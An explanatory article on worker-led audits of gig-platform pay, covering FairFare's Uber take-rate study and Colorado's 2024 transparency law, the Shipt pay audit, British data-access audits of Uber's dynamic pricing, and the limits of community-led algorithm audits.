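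Drivers were interested in investigating misleading bonus offers, but these disappear within 15 to 30 seconds, and taking screenshots while driving is dangerous. An organiser suggested studying take rates instead, meaning the share of each passenger's payment that the platform keeps. The researchers then proposed that passengers scan a code in the car and enter the price they had paid. Drivers warned that a passenger might complain and Uber might then remove the driver from the app. So the team switched to Argyle, a payroll data service that retrieves a driver's Uber history, including passenger prices, once the driver logs in. FairFare covered only Uber because Argyle's data for Lyft did not include passenger prices.

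The formula leaves out tips:

Take rate = platform fees ÷ (passenger's price − tip) × 100

In an invented example, a passenger pays $30, including a $4 tip. Uber keeps $7.80, and the driver gets $18.20 plus the tip. Uber's take rate, which excludes the tip, is $7.80 ÷ $26, or 30%.

The union recruited 45 drivers, who shared records of 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024. The average take rate on those rides was also 30%. It peaked at about 44% in 2021–2022 and fell to about 24% by 2024. When high demand pushed up prices, the most common take rate was 39%, compared with 27% at other times, so drivers did not get the full benefit of the higher fares.

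The 30% is probably an average of the rates for individual rides. The average fee, price and tip imply that Uber kept about 34% of passengers' total payments, excluding tips. The two figures can differ because averaging the rates gives a $6 ride as much weight as a $60 one.

FairFare also drops rides on which Uber lost money. Suppose the driver in the example next picks up a passenger with a discount, who pays $10 while the driver gets $12. Uber's fee is −$2, so its take rate is −20%. The average take rate for the two rides is 5%, but FairFare would discard the second and report 30%. Dropping such rides makes the published average somewhat too high, though the real effect must be far smaller than in this extreme example.

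The take rate includes money that the company spends on costs such as insurance, so it is not the same as profit. If $3 of the $7.80 went on insurance, the take rate would still be 30%. A Colorado bill, HB26-1273 (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), defines the term in the same way, counting money that the company keeps to cover taxes, fees and running costs. Uber blames its rising share of fares on insurance costs, but Chemello (2026), in *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*, considers this explanation incomplete.

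### Did FairFare change the law?

In June 2024, Colorado's governor signed a transparency law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for Transportation Network Companies* (2024). It required ride-hailing companies, from February 2025, to show drivers and passengers after each ride what the passenger paid and what the driver received, before tips. It also set rules for suspending drivers or removing them from an app.

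Organisers told the researchers that FairFare had helped them negotiate and had influenced the bill's wording, and that individual rides with take rates of 80% or more were especially useful. However, this evidence comes from an interview with two organisers who planned to keep working with the team. Calacci and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot trace any phrase in the law to their data.

The union got only part of what it wanted. A draft of the law would have required apps to display take rates, according to News From The States' *Colorado bill aims to increase transparency for Uber, Lyft driver pay*. The final law leaves drivers to calculate the rate themselves and does not cap it. Still, OnLabor's *The Untapped Potential of Rideshare Take Rate Disclosure Requirements* notes that most attempts to pass such laws have failed against intense opposition from gig companies. FairFare probably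 strengthened the union's case, but nobody can tell whether the law would have passed without it.

Uber warned Colorado drivers that they would lose benefits under the new law, including the option to choose a work area. A driver from a Colorado union replied that the law didn't require this, according to Voice Media Group.

### Requesting the records from Uber

British drivers have used data protection law to get more complete records. Anyone in the UK or the EU can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, makes these requests for drivers who give signed permission. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) audits Uber using the records obtained this way, which cover 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

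Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic" pricing in London, under which the passenger's price and the driver's pay vary separately. In the following year, most of the drivers earned less per hour and spent more time waiting for jobs, although a few earned more. Uber's median share rose, and on some trips Uber kept as much as 50% of the fare.

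Hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal, whose ruling the Supreme Court upheld, also counted the time drivers spend logged in and available for work. After discussing the data with drivers and organisers, Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay both ways. It fell on both measures, so the finding did not depend on the definition drivers preferred.

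A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that dynamic pricing caused the fall, since the number of drivers or the demand for rides may have changed at the same time. The dispute moved to court in September 2026, when Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). In the lawsuit, the organisation claims that affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. It also alleges breaches of privacy law (Booth, 2026, *Uber drivers launch European class action over 'soulless' and 'scary' AI algorithm*). Uber can contest these allegations with its own records.

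Other workers are using the same legal right. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) applies European data protection law to the jobs of content moderators in Africa.

### What outsiders can and cannot establish

Pay records can show what happened to the people who shared them, but rarely why, because outsiders don't know which factors an algorithm uses or how much weight it gives each one.

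The Shipt audit was unusually conclusive because the old formula was public. If Shipt replaced V2 with another secret formula, workers could compare their average pay before and after, but they couldn't calculate what V2 would have paid for a particular order. So an algorithm is easiest to audit when it first replaces a published rule, and organisers who wait may lose that chance.

Missing information also limits what outsiders can investigate. Neither Shipt's screenshots nor FairFare's ride records included workers' race or sex, so the researchers could not test for racial or sex discrimination. Data requests produce more detail, but in categories the company designed for its own purposes. The company may also resist these requests. Calacci and Pentland report that a 2021 ruling ordered the ride-hailing firms Uber and Ola to share data that Worker Info Exchange had requested.

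An auditor with access to the model could enter the same trip for two different drivers and see whether the pay changed. This would reveal far more about how the algorithm works, but it would not determine what share of a fare a company should keep.

### Volunteers with a grievance

Companies can object that these audits rely on volunteers who have something to gain. Workers who think they have lost money have more reason to send in their records, and organisers recruit through groups where workers share complaints. This can greatly exaggerate how common losses are. If only 20% of Shipt's workers had lost pay, but they were three times as likely to take part as other workers, about 43% of participants would show a loss. The audits could also understate losses if the workers who lost most had already quit.

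The 41% figure is therefore a poor guide to Shipt's whole workforce of about 200,000. But self-selection does not weaken the audit's finding that nearly 60 individual workers had taken a pay cut that Shipt hadn't announced.

Workers could also have sent only their worst weeks. FairFare and the British audit largely avoid this problem because they collect a driver's history from Uber's records. Two members of the FairFare team also took rides together, one as driver and one as passenger, and confirmed that Argyle's figures matched what each saw in the app.

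Publishing the methods also helps, because critics can look for mistakes like the missing loss-making rides. FairFare's code is open, although outsiders can't rerun the analysis without the drivers' private records. The researchers also published results that did not help the campaigns. The Shipt audit reported that average pay had risen. Colorado drivers guessed that Uber kept 55% of their fares, but the true figure for those surveyed was 33%. That was still above the 21% they considered fair.

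The organisers were more selective. Calacci and colleagues say that when the data did not support the organisers' arguments, the organisers looked for other data that did. Campaigners are entitled to do this, but it makes a striking number in a leaflet less trustworthy than the audit behind it.

An auditor paid by Shipt could have examined every worker's records, which would have eliminated self-selection. But Shipt has its own interests, and it could have limited the audit to average pay or kept the results private. *Community-led AI Audits* (Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum) argues that independent auditors avoid the conflicting incentives of companies that report on themselves. Ideally, an independent auditor would have the company's full records, and workers would help choose the questions. Until then, Shipt could answer the charge of bias by publishing how many of its workers gained and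 how many lost.

### Choosing the system first

Galdon-Clavell and colleagues work with the Eticas Foundation, which has developed a nine-step method for audits with affected communities. The first six steps are planning: choosing a system, studying its context, identifying everyone involved, checking what data is available, building alliances and designing the audit. The auditors and the community then collect data, analyse it and recommend changes.

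A shorter statement of the method, Eticas Foundation's *Community-led AI Audits*, begins with the choice of system and gives community members a crucial role in it. The Shipt workers chose the system they audited, whereas PHAWM's participants examined systems that researchers had already picked. The choice matters because an organisation that invites an audit can steer people towards its less controversial systems.

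Practice may be looser. The longer account says that auditors can also start the process, and none of its three case studies describes affected people choosing the system:

- In an audit of RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, a civil rights group helped with the method and interviews. The prisoners whom the scores affected were the least aware that RisCanvi existed.
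- In an audit of a face-scanning system that priced life insurance in Spain, an organisation for people with Down syndrome recruited participants, who donated data.
- In a study of whether ride-hailing apps treat Roma neighbourhoods differently, a Roma organisation supplied a map of settlements that official records lacked.

The RisCanvi case also shows that people can't ask for an audit of a system they have never heard of. Shipt's workers could see their pay change, but a prisoner may never learn that a score influenced a decision. In such cases, someone else may have to draw attention to the problem.

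Eticas ranks its methods by how directly they involve the community. Experiments that members help design come first, crowdsourcing data second, and inspecting a system's code, with members as advisers and observers, last. But people who only donate data have no more say over the audit than those who only advise, so they are not co-creators on the strict definition.

### Did the workers need researchers?

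None of the three pay audits was entirely in workers' hands:

| | Shipt | FairFare in Colorado | Uber in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Workers and organisers | Researchers, who approached a union | Worker Info Exchange was already collecting data; researchers joined it |
| Who chose the questions | Organisers and researchers, by consensus | An organiser suggested take rates; both sides agreed | Researchers, with Worker Info Exchange and drivers |
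| Who analysed the data | Researchers | Researchers | Researchers |
| Who held the data | Researchers; organisers could export it | Researchers; the union received reports | Worker Info Exchange; researchers received a copy without names |

At Shipt, organisers talked to workers individually and brought their concerns to the meetings that settled the five research questions. They also edited the tool's messages and recruited the participants, whereas Kim and colleagues found that researchers do the recruiting in most participatory AI projects. The organisers were clearly co-creators, but most of the 201 people who sent in screenshots had no say in the analysis.

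Those workers could download their own records and received statistics about their pay in return for taking part. Calacci and Pentland admit that workers did not "own" the data. They were the paper's only authors and thanked two organisers by first name. FairFare's authors included a part-time organiser with the partner union and a part-time Uber driver, which gave workers' perspectives more weight in the research but also made the authors less detached from the dispute.

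The Shipt workers discovered the problem and started testing it without a designer. They could work out $5 plus 7.5% with a calculator, and the organisers were already filling in a spreadsheet. The researchers made it possible to process thousands of orders, catch errors and send each worker an answer. Uber's records were harder to process because each driver's data came in 40 to 45 files. Binns and colleagues built a tool that let Worker Info Exchange's staff process these files without programming skills.

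Technical skill did not always lead to a better plan, as the drivers showed when they rejected the code for passengers to scan. But workers still depend on people with that skill. By 2022 no group of workers had used the Shipt Calculator without researchers, and Calacci and Pentland call this dependence a major weakness. A union with its own analyst could repeat an audit whenever a company changed its pay, without waiting for a university to get a grant.
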